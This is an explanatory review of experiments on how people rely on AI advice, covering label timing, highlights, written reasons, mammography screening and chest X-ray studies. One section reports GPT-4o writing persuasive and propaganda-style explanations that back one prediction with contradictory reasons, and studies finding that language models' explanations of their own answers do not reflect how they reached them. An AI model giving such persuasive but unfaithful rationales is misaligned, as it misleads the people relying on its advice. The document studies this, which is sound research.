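Chen and colleagues calculated over-reliance from people's errors when the AI was wrong, and under-reliance from their errors when it was right.

| Screen | Tutors' errors, AI wrong | Novices' errors, AI wrong | Tutors' errors, AI right | Novices' errors, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Label | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
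| Label and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Label and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Without AI help, tutors made the same mistake as the AI on 51.6% of the items it got wrong. With the label, they did so on 66.0%, so the label accounts for about 14 of the 66 points of apparent over-reliance. For novices, it accounts for about 22 of 75.5 points.

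The harm looks larger as a share of what people got right on their own. Tutors working alone answered 48.4% of these items correctly. Seeing the wrong label reduced the number of correct answers by 30% for tutors and 47% for novices.

Unaided tutors made mistakes about twice as often on the items GPT-4 got wrong as on the others. They would therefore have agreed with GPT-4 on 70% of items without seeing its labels, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's.

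Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance (p = 0.004 for each), while highlights had no significant effect on either. With both groups combined, written reasons lowered the share of wrong labels that people rejected from 28% to 22%, and the share of right labels they rejected from 16% to 13%, a drop of about a fifth in each case. If the reasons had helped people recognise GPT-4's mistakes, rejections of right labels should have fallen by a larger proportion than rejections of wrong ones. Accuracy still rose by just over a point because right labels outnumbered wrong ones four to one, but the increase was not significant.

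### Why tutors gained less than novices

The label alone raised novices' accuracy by 2.8 points and tutors' by 0.7. Novices followed it more than tutors did. They gained about seven points of overall accuracy from the 80% of items where the label was right and lost more than four from the 20% where it was wrong. Tutors gained 3.6 points and lost 2.9.

Chen and colleagues suggest that tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, but report no measure of confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* offers some support for the confidence explanation, from visual puzzles. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, 82% of those with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer, compared with 36% of those with the highest.

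The tutors had little reason to resist on the basis of expertise, because they were no more accurate than the novices when both groups worked alone. Their training may have given them firm opinions about praise that didn't always match the official verdicts. Age could also matter, since the tutors averaged 22 years old and the novices 39.

It isn't certain that the tutors benefited less, because Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much AI help improved accuracy (p = 0.34). There is stronger evidence that tutors followed the label less. When shown the label alone, they accepted significantly fewer wrong labels than novices did, and also significantly fewer right ones.

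Tutors' caution would have made them more accurate than novices if the model had been much worse, right less than about 57% of the time. This assumes that each group would still have accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as it did with the actual model.

### Highlights that a language model writes

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reproduce the tutor's response with formatting tags around the parts that met the standard for effective praise. GPT-4 generated these tags as it generates any other text. The highlights are therefore a further judgement about the response, and the highlighted words need not be the ones that led to the label. In the hotel experiments, by contrast, the highlights showed the weights that produced the linear model's label.

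*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same point about language models' explanations of their own answers. A model produces the explanation the same way it produces the answer, without access to how it reached that answer.

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested whether the sentences a language model picks out affect its judgement. Models scored transcripts of elementary maths lessons from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Language models listed the ten sentences they judged most influential, and the researchers deleted those sentences one by one and scored the transcript again. These deletions typically changed the score less than deleting sentences chosen by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a model's output.

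This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Bueno and colleagues applied SHAP to smaller models trained for the task, whose scores may change more easily. But the sentences SHAP chose also affected the language models' scores, while the language models' own choices had a limited and inconsistent effect. *From Plausible to Actionable* objects to deletion tests in general, partly because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Bueno and colleagues reduced this problem by turning off randomness in the models' output.

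A highlight can be useful even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its label. A tutor who overlooks a phrase about effort may judge the praise better once the phrase is highlighted. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly accepts that a fluent rationale can convey a possible reason, even when it doesn't identify the source of the decision. But such a highlight can't show the tutor whether GPT-4's label had a sound basis.

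People can easily mistake a model's reason about the case for information about the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants read a model's explanation of one answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because the explanation was persuasive but irrelevant to the model's next answer.

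### More confident but no more accurate

Participants in the tutoring experiment saw the label and the reasons at the same time, whereas the 27 master's students in the visual puzzle study saw the model's answer and its explanation one after the other. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one missing, and students chose from eight possible answers. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the model's answer and again after seeing its explanation.

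| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The rise in confidence after the explanation was small but significant (p = 0.010). Half the session used written reasons and half used heatmaps, so the result covers both. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

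Students read on the screen that the AI was about 76% accurate. This figure roughly summarized the accuracy of two models, one right 87.9% of the time and the other 62.5%. The AI did worse on the puzzles the students saw, which the researchers had chosen partly for their difficulty. In a follow-up analysis of 206 trials, the published percentages imply that it was right in 108, or 52%. A student who believed the 76% figure would have trusted the AI too much.

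A study of political news found the same rise in confidence. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 Mechanical Turk workers to classify short news extracts as left, centre or right. Each worker classified three extracts alone, then classified them again after seeing GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence explanation or a more detailed one in three points. The researchers compared the answers with the political leaning that AllSides, a media-rating site, assigns to each publisher.

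People's confidence rose by almost half a point on a seven-point scale, and the rise was nearly the same whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's. The share of people's answers that matched the publisher's label rose from 68% to 76% when GPT-4o's label also matched it, and fell from 26% to 18% when GPT-4o's didn't.

People changed their answers in 7.5% of cases after a brief explanation and in 19.9% after a detailed one, but the extra changes brought no overall improvement. In the detailed group, 14 answers changed from not matching the publisher's leaning to matching it, and 14 changed the other way. In the brief group, five changed in each direction.

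GPT-4o matched the publishers' leanings 49% of the time, and people working alone did so 47% of the time. If people had switched to its label at random, their accuracy would also have stayed almost the same, so the results are no evidence that they switched in the right cases.

The participants also agreed more with one another after seeing the explanations. Researchers who collect such labels often treat agreement as a sign of quality, but here it rose because the participants had read the same advice.

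The study can't show what reasons add to a label, because everyone saw at least a brief reason. GPT-4o also labelled eight of the 60 articles differently in the two conditions, although leaving these out did not change the main result. A publisher's usual leaning is an imperfect guide to a single extract. Two trained researchers who classified the extracts matched the publisher's leaning in 90% and 82% of cases. A reader who disagrees with that leaning after reading a good explanation may have judged the extract better.

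### Three arguments for the same prediction

If written reasons work mainly by persuasion, making them more persuasive should make people follow the model more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half whether adults earned more than $108,000 a year. Participants read a table of facts about each student or adult and saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. After each answer, they learned whether they were right.

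The researchers told GPT-4o to give its prediction first and then explain it. One prompt asked only for an explanation, another asked for a persuasive style, and the third asked for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three prompts for 111 of 116 people, and the experiment drew its cases only from those 111.

One student's parents had both finished high school but gone no further. The persuasive explanation presented this as a disadvantage the student was overcoming, the propaganda explanation presented it as proof that the family valued education, and the plain explanation left it out. All three supported the same prediction, "pass". The explanations evidently depended on the style the prompt asked for, so they can't have been a reliable record of why the model predicted a pass.

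Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), but people followed the prediction significantly more often with a plain explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The increase with the persuasive version was not significant, and the propaganda version had even less effect. Perhaps people were unconvinced by the propaganda version, which accused anyone who doubted the student of "a baseless attack" on their potential. People also took longer with it, even though the researchers started timing only after the full text had appeared.

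In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Adding explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as of right ones, and so weakened this distinction. This fits the tutoring results.

The plain version's success suggests that written reasons can persuade people without persuasive language. A plain list of relevant facts may be more convincing because it looks like evidence. In the 2019 hotel experiment, even highlights on random words made people follow the label more often.

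### When reasons help people catch mistakes

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) sometimes showed people reasons against an AI's answer as well as reasons for it. High-school graduates judged whether the AI had correctly solved maths, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight problems, of which the AI had solved four correctly, and each group had 25 people. The shares of wrong answers that people accepted, given below, are calculated from the published accuracies.

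| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasons for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full working | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided reasons and the model's working are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures suggest that people did learn something from them. Reasons for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by about five, and the model's working did a little better. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements and has a standard error of about five points, so the experiment can't establish whether these differences are real.

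People accepted clearly fewer wrong answers when they saw reasons on both sides than when they saw one-sided reasons. Seeing both sides did not make them more accurate than seeing the model's working, because they also accepted fewer right answers. Two-sided reasons are preferable if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

The best evidence that written reasons can inform people comes from another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In it, 80 students received ten LSAT questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly. The students saw ChatGPT-5's answer either alone or with one of three additions.

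| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's reasons scored 72.5% and were the only group to do better than the AI. Accepting every answer would have given them 60%. They scored higher because they also corrected nearly half of the AI's mistakes, so persuasion alone can't explain their result.

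ChatGPT-5's reasons differed from those in the tutoring experiment because the researchers had asked it for a sentence or two about each of the four options. When it chose the wrong option, students could still compare what it had written about that option with what it had written about the right one. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so students could check the reasons against the text. Rereading a student's background, by contrast, could not settle whether they would pass the class.

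This result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each group had only 20 students, and the AI was wrong on only four questions, so one or two unusually helpful explanations could account for much of the difference. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The result contrasts with the LSAT result of Bansal and colleagues, who found no significant benefit from adding explanations of the two most likely answers to a screen that already showed the AI's confidence.

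The same researchers found nothing similar with visual puzzles. Among 100 students, those who read a language model's reasons corrected 16% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities from a different model. The differences between the groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). Reasons in words may be harder to check against a grid of shapes than against a written argument. But the model, the task and the content of the reasons all changed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which of these mattered. A direct test would use the same LSAT questions and the same model, showing some people only its case for the chosen answer and others its comments on all four answers.

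## A television game show and other tests of when the label appears

In the hotel experiments, people saw the label from the start, but in the dating and loan experiments they first answered alone. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this answer-first design as classic and widely used in studies of human and AI decisions. Much of what researchers know about reliance therefore comes from labels shown after people had already answered. If a label's effect depends on whether people have already made up their minds, the description of a level such as "predicted label" is incomplete unless it includes when the label appears.

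Showing the label early can point people to useful evidence, but they may make up their minds before examining it. If people judge first and see the label afterwards, their first judgement is independent, but they may no longer be willing to change it.

### Split or steal

Each episode of *Golden Balls*, a British game show that ran from 2007 to 2009, ended with two contestants choosing privately whether to split or steal a prize, which averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. The contestants talked for about 20 seconds before choosing. Almost all of them said they would split, but 46% stole.

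In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) asked people to watch these conversations and estimate the chance that a contestant would steal. People were right 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used the contestants' facial expressions, words, voices and ages, and the size of the prize, was right 65.6% of the time.

In a second experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 videos. One group had no help. The other two groups saw flags showing the algorithm's prediction on four of the videos. Two flags marked the contestant as very likely to steal, and two as very unlikely to. One of these groups saw the flag before the video. The other watched the video, thought about a guess, and then saw the flag on the next screen, where they entered their estimate. Three of the four flags were right, but participants did not know how accurate the algorithm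 was.

| | No flags | Flag before video | Flag after video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "split" flag | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "steal" flag | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct guesses, "split" flag | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct guesses, "steal" flag | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct guesses, videos without flags | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |

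The group without flags saw the same videos, and its estimates for the two kinds differed by six points. Late flags widened the gap to 16 points and early flags to 38.

On the flagged videos, people with early flags were right about 12 percentage points more often, on average, than people without flags, and people with late flags were right about three points more often. Only the early flags improved accuracy significantly. Some of the 12-point difference was luck, because the early-flag group also did three points better on videos without flags, even before the first flag had appeared.

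The early flags influenced people strongly, but not too strongly. Someone with no insight into the contestants should have put the chance of stealing at about 75% after a "steal" flag and 25% after a "split" flag. Early flags moved people's estimates fairly close to these figures, and late flags moved them much less.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who see the flag first can look for signs that it is right, while people who watch the video first compare the flag with an opinion they already hold. Participants' own accounts fit this. Of those shown early flags, 17% said they had relied only on their own judgement, compared with 40% of those shown late flags. Both groups thought the flags were right about 60% of the time, so a lower opinion of the algorithm doesn't explain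 the difference. Saving effort doesn't either, since both groups spent about the same time on each video.

The design allows another explanation. The late flag appeared on a different screen from the video, so people probably had to check it against their memory of the conversation. It might work better if they could watch the video again.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also sorted 13 earlier studies by when the advice came. The advice had an effect in all nine studies where it came before people formed a judgement, and in none of the four where it came after. One of the four is Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment on people's plans for the week. Judges in that experiment read each statement before seeing the model's score, which may be part of why they ignored the score. But the 13 studies differ in much more than timing, and the list omits the dating experiment, where a late label did change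 people's answers.

### Dog X-rays

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders directly with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave its confidence that each finding was present, and a red triangle marked those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight entered a provisional reading first and could revise it after seeing the output.

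Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who read the images first (p = 0.07, significant by the threshold the researchers had chosen). Almost all of this difference came from less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%.

The triangle itself also affected what radiologists reported. Radiologists in the early group reported 20% of the findings when the AI's confidence was just below 60%, and 48% when it was just above. The late group's figures were 25% and 40%. That group had made nearly all its decisions before seeing any triangles, so its 15-point rise must mostly reflect real differences between the findings. The triangle therefore probably accounts for about 13 points of the early group's 28-point rise.

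For findings on which radiologists usually agree, and whose correct answer is therefore most certain, the early group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right, and the late group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the early group was right 62% of the time and the late group 66%. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for the early group, 90% for the late group and 94% for the AI alone.

The late group changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, which is about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with it. They called the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the early group, although this difference was not significant. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so reading first did not take longer. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that it takes effort for radiologists to stop and reconsider decisions they have just made.

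People who state an opinion before receiving advice often give the advice too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) cites this result from studies of human advice and reports similar behaviour with AI recommendations. But the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) held less firmly to their own views. Their estimates with AI help lay on average about halfway between their independent estimates and the AI's, whether or not moving towards the AI made the estimate better.

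The form of the answer may explain part of this contrast. People can adjust an estimate on a scale by any amount, but they can only keep or reverse a yes-or-no diagnosis. A radiologist whose private estimate rises from 10% to 35% still answers "no". The game show results fit this explanation, since late flags changed people's estimates significantly but seldom moved them across the 50% line that decided whether a guess was correct.

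### Making people commit, wait or ask

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept a suggestion. They asked 199 Mechanical Turk workers to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing the ingredient that was next highest in carbohydrates.

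Two of the screens showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three others delayed them. One made people commit to an answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| Screen | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion at once | 56% | 8% |
| Commit, wait or ask | 57% | 27% |

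The delayed designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. People would have got 49% of these meals right without help, so those with a delay still lost nearly half of their correct answers to the wrong suggestions.

Overall accuracy barely changed, because the delays also made people less likely to follow good suggestions. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67% if they had to commit to their own answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

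The three delayed designs did not differ significantly from one another. Committing to an answer may therefore matter less than having time to form one, which people also have while they wait.

People found the delayed designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though not significantly so. Across the experiment, the more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the one that makes them do worst when the AI is wrong.

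Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the delays raised the share of fully correct answers, with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The researchers warn that such designs may mostly help people who already do better. The evidence for this is mixed, because the two groups gained about equally on finding the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The high scorers were also the ones who trusted and liked the delayed designs significantly less.

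### Summaries before or after reviews

Amazon shows shoppers an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this order with 278 people and four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either the AI summary or four reviews, and again after seeing the other. The researchers reworded real summaries to make a positive and a negative summary for each product, either of which could agree or conflict with the reviews.

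When people read the summary before the reviews, it moved their attitude to the product in the summary's direction by an average of about 0.89 points on a five-point scale. When they read it after the reviews, it moved their attitude by 0.39 points. The figures for how likely they were to buy the product were 0.82 and 0.38. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second.

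Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whichever source they see first. Their results support this for summaries but hardly for reviews, which still changed people's minds when they came second. A summary may add little for someone who has just read several reviews, while reviews give details that a summary leaves out. A label shown late may have little effect for the same reason, since it gives people an answer but no new evidence about the case.

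Participants often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. Asking people whether a label affected their decision is therefore a poor way to find out. The ratings had no right answer, so the experiment can't show which order led to better judgements.

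### Which order suits which task

Suppose that showing a label early, compared with late, makes people g points more accurate when the model is right and l points less accurate when it is wrong. With a model that is right in a share m of cases, the early label gives higher accuracy if

m · g > (1 − m) · l

or, equivalently, if m is above l/(g + l). In the X-ray experiment, g was about two points and l about four, which puts the threshold at 67%. With the meals, g was about five and l about 19, so the threshold was 79%. The AI there was right 75% of the time, which is why delaying its suggestions made so little difference overall. Both thresholds are rough, especially the first, which rests on 19 radiologists.

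Showing the label early suits tasks like the game show, where people barely beat chance and so have little judgement of their own to lose. It may also suit long checklists on which people tend to overlook items. The radiologists said the AI helped most with minor findings.

A late label is better when people often know the answer in cases the model gets wrong, as with the meals, or when accepting a wrong label would do serious harm. It also suits organisations that want two independent opinions, since radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed more with one another than those who read the images first.

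Results differ on how much people use a label that appears late. The radiologists ignored nearly all of the advice, while the people judging meals still accepted about half of the wrong suggestions after a delay. Students in the three-stage puzzle study made good use of a late answer. Skill may explain some of the difference, since the radiologists had good reason to trust their own reading and the others were often unsure. But results differ among lay people too. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found that committing to an answer first improved predictions slightly, while a similar experiment by Fogliato and others found no difference.

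Fogliato and colleagues propose keeping the early label but asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a high-confidence AI label on a critical finding. This could make them think harder, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so they might accept more wrong labels. Another option is to show unsigned highlights first and the label only after the person has answered. The highlights could direct attention without revealing the label, though none of these experiments tested that combination.

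## Doctors with marked images, scores and recommendations

Radiologists worked with highlights for years before the hotel experiments. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography. CAD marks spots on a breast X-ray that might be cancer and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. Like the red words in the toxicity experiment, the marks all point towards one answer, in this case cancer.

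### Thousands of marks for a few cancers

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 women's mammograms with and without CAD. Thirty-one of the women had interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds. The radiologists saw the mammograms from the earlier screening, which had found nothing. CAD placed 340 marks, almost three per woman, but only about 18 fell on a visible cancer. It marked the images of 82% of the women without cancer.

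With the marks, radiologists called more women back for further tests, whether or not they had cancer. The recall rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% for women with cancer and from 16.9% to 23.9% for the others. A quarter of the women in the test had cancer, whereas radiologists find about five cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary screening. If recall rates rose as much there as in the test, the marks would cause roughly 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The true ratio could be quite different, since the test used only cancers that an earlier screening had missed.

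The same arithmetic may explain why false marks make radiologists less attentive. At three marks per woman, a radiologist reading 1,000 women's mammograms would have to check nearly 3,000 false marks, and those mammograms might contain five cancers. Dismissing a mark is almost always right, so it easily becomes a habit, and the radiologist may then dismiss the rare mark on a cancer too.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared American mammograms from everyday practice, about 496,000 read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference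 was statistically significant.

Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD, however, sensitivity was significantly lower with it. Perhaps they looked less carefully at areas CAD had not marked. Comparing radiologists with themselves rules out differences in skill between doctors, but the study was not randomised, so the women or clinics may also have differed.

### What radiologists saw in the MASAI trial

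The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer AI system on about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

In the screening that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start, both in their list of cases and beside the image. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas and rated each one from 1 to 98. These marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on at the end of their reading. The AI separately flagged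 roughly the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they limited the marks to about 30% of examinations to avoid disturbing the reading or causing false alarms. The older CAD system had marked the mammograms of most of the healthy women.

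| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), which reports the trial's final results. The trial's main test was whether the AI group had over 20% more interval cancers, and the results showed that it did not. The difference in interval cancers was not significant, but the rise in sensitivity was (p = 0.031).

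### Sorting or display?

The trial had only two groups, so it can't separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of showing scores and marks, but the published counts give a partial answer.

The saving in work came from using the AI's score to decide which women's images got a second reading. The expected total is 61,257 readings, counting one for each woman, a second for the 3,800 with a score of 10 and the 368 whom the AI failed to score, and two more for each of the 2,023 cases that went to a consensus meeting. This is almost exactly the number of readings that took place.

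The reason for the extra cancers found is less clear, but sorting alone is unlikely to explain them. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that two readers find 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader. Removing the second reader from more than 90% of examinations should therefore have lowered detection slightly, if it had any effect. Yet radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Most of this increase probably came from the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the women at highest risk. Sorting could have contributed indirectly, if a lighter workload left radiologists more alert. A third group with the same sorting but no AI output on the screen would have shown how much sorting contributed.

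Hernström and colleagues write that they intended to prime radiologists with "a beneficial bias", so that knowing the risk would make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. A faint shadow deserves more attention in a woman with a score of 10 than in one with a score of 7 or below, because among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 in the first group and one of every 5,000 in the second.

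Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the AI's highest-risk flag, despite the instruction. Lång and colleagues report that, among the first 80,000 participants, 72% of the flagged women who were recalled had cancer. Recalling every flagged woman in that part of the trial would have raised total recalls by about a third.

### A probability beside a chest X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the display without any sorting. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

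Seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, while seeing the clinical history did. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to errors in how radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own. They gave the AI's estimate too little weight and treated it as statistically independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

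If two pieces of evidence are independent, the rule for combining them is

combined odds = prior odds × L_own × L_AI

where each L is how many times more likely that evidence is if the patient has the condition than if not. Suppose half of the patients have pneumonia, so the prior odds are 1. A radiologist's reading alone favours pneumonia by 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI either agrees, at 90%, or disagrees, at 10%. Suppose also that the AI has already taken account of everything the radiologist noticed. The radiologist's reading then adds nothing, and the best estimate is the AI's.

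| | AI agrees | AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 90% | 10% |
| Treating the readings as independent | 97% | 31% |
| Also giving the AI half its proper weight | 92% | 57% |

In the last row, "half weight" means taking the square root of L_AI, so evidence of 9 to 1 counts as 3 to 1. When the AI agrees with the radiologist, the two errors nearly cancel. When it disagrees, both pull the estimate towards the radiologist's own opinion, and together they turn a probable "no" into a "yes". The AI's advice therefore has too little effect exactly when it could correct a mistake. Real radiologists often notice something the AI missed, so the best estimate would usually lie between the first two rows.

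A radiologist using the MASAI score could similarly count the same evidence twice, because a suspicious shadow they see in the image has already raised the score.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, a case should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers, and the physician Eric Topol similarly argue for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists. MASAI is some evidence against abandoning AI assistance, because a radiologist read every examination with the AI's score in view and the group found more cancers. But MASAI also assigned second readers by risk and told radiologists what to do with the highest scores, whereas the X-ray experiment left them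 to interpret a probability themselves.

### Highlighted regions when the advice is wrong

A highlighted region might help a doctor see that a model has looked in the wrong place. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of explaining a diagnosis to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician judged eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the patient's X-ray with the region that supported the diagnosis marked, while others were given a similar X-ray from an earlier case for comparison.

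| | Accuracy, advice right | Accuracy, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked region | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar case | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Marked regions made physicians significantly more accurate when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, physicians answered incorrectly about three-quarters of the time with either explanation. These figures alone don't show how many would have made the same mistakes without advice.

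Physicians shown marked regions also spent less time considering the advice and agreed with it faster, whether or not it was right. Marked regions raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. On accuracy alone, they are still the better choice if the model is right more than a quarter of the time, as any reasonable model would be.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether highlights protect clinicians from a model with a systematic bias. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. One of the biased models overdiagnosed pneumonia in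 patients aged 80 or over. Highlights showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, and for the biased models these parts could be irrelevant, such as low-density bones.

| Shown to clinicians | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with highlights | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with highlights | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding highlights raised it by only about two. That increase was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. Highlights may offer some protection, but most of the harm probably remains.

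A highlight shows which part of an image influenced a model's diagnosis, but the clinician has to work out why. A highlight on the lungs is consistent with a correct diagnosis of pneumonia and with most incorrect ones. A highlight on a bone is a better warning of an error, but only if the clinician knows that the model should have ignored the bone and doesn't assume it detected something a person would miss.

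### Injured children and a countdown clock

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues compared information with and without a recommendation in emergency care in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025). Their 35 participants, from six American health systems, were 20 surgical staff, ten emergency physicians and five critical care physicians. Many were still in training. Each watched 12 simulated cases, based on injured children treated at one hospital, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had to answer within 30 seconds of its end.

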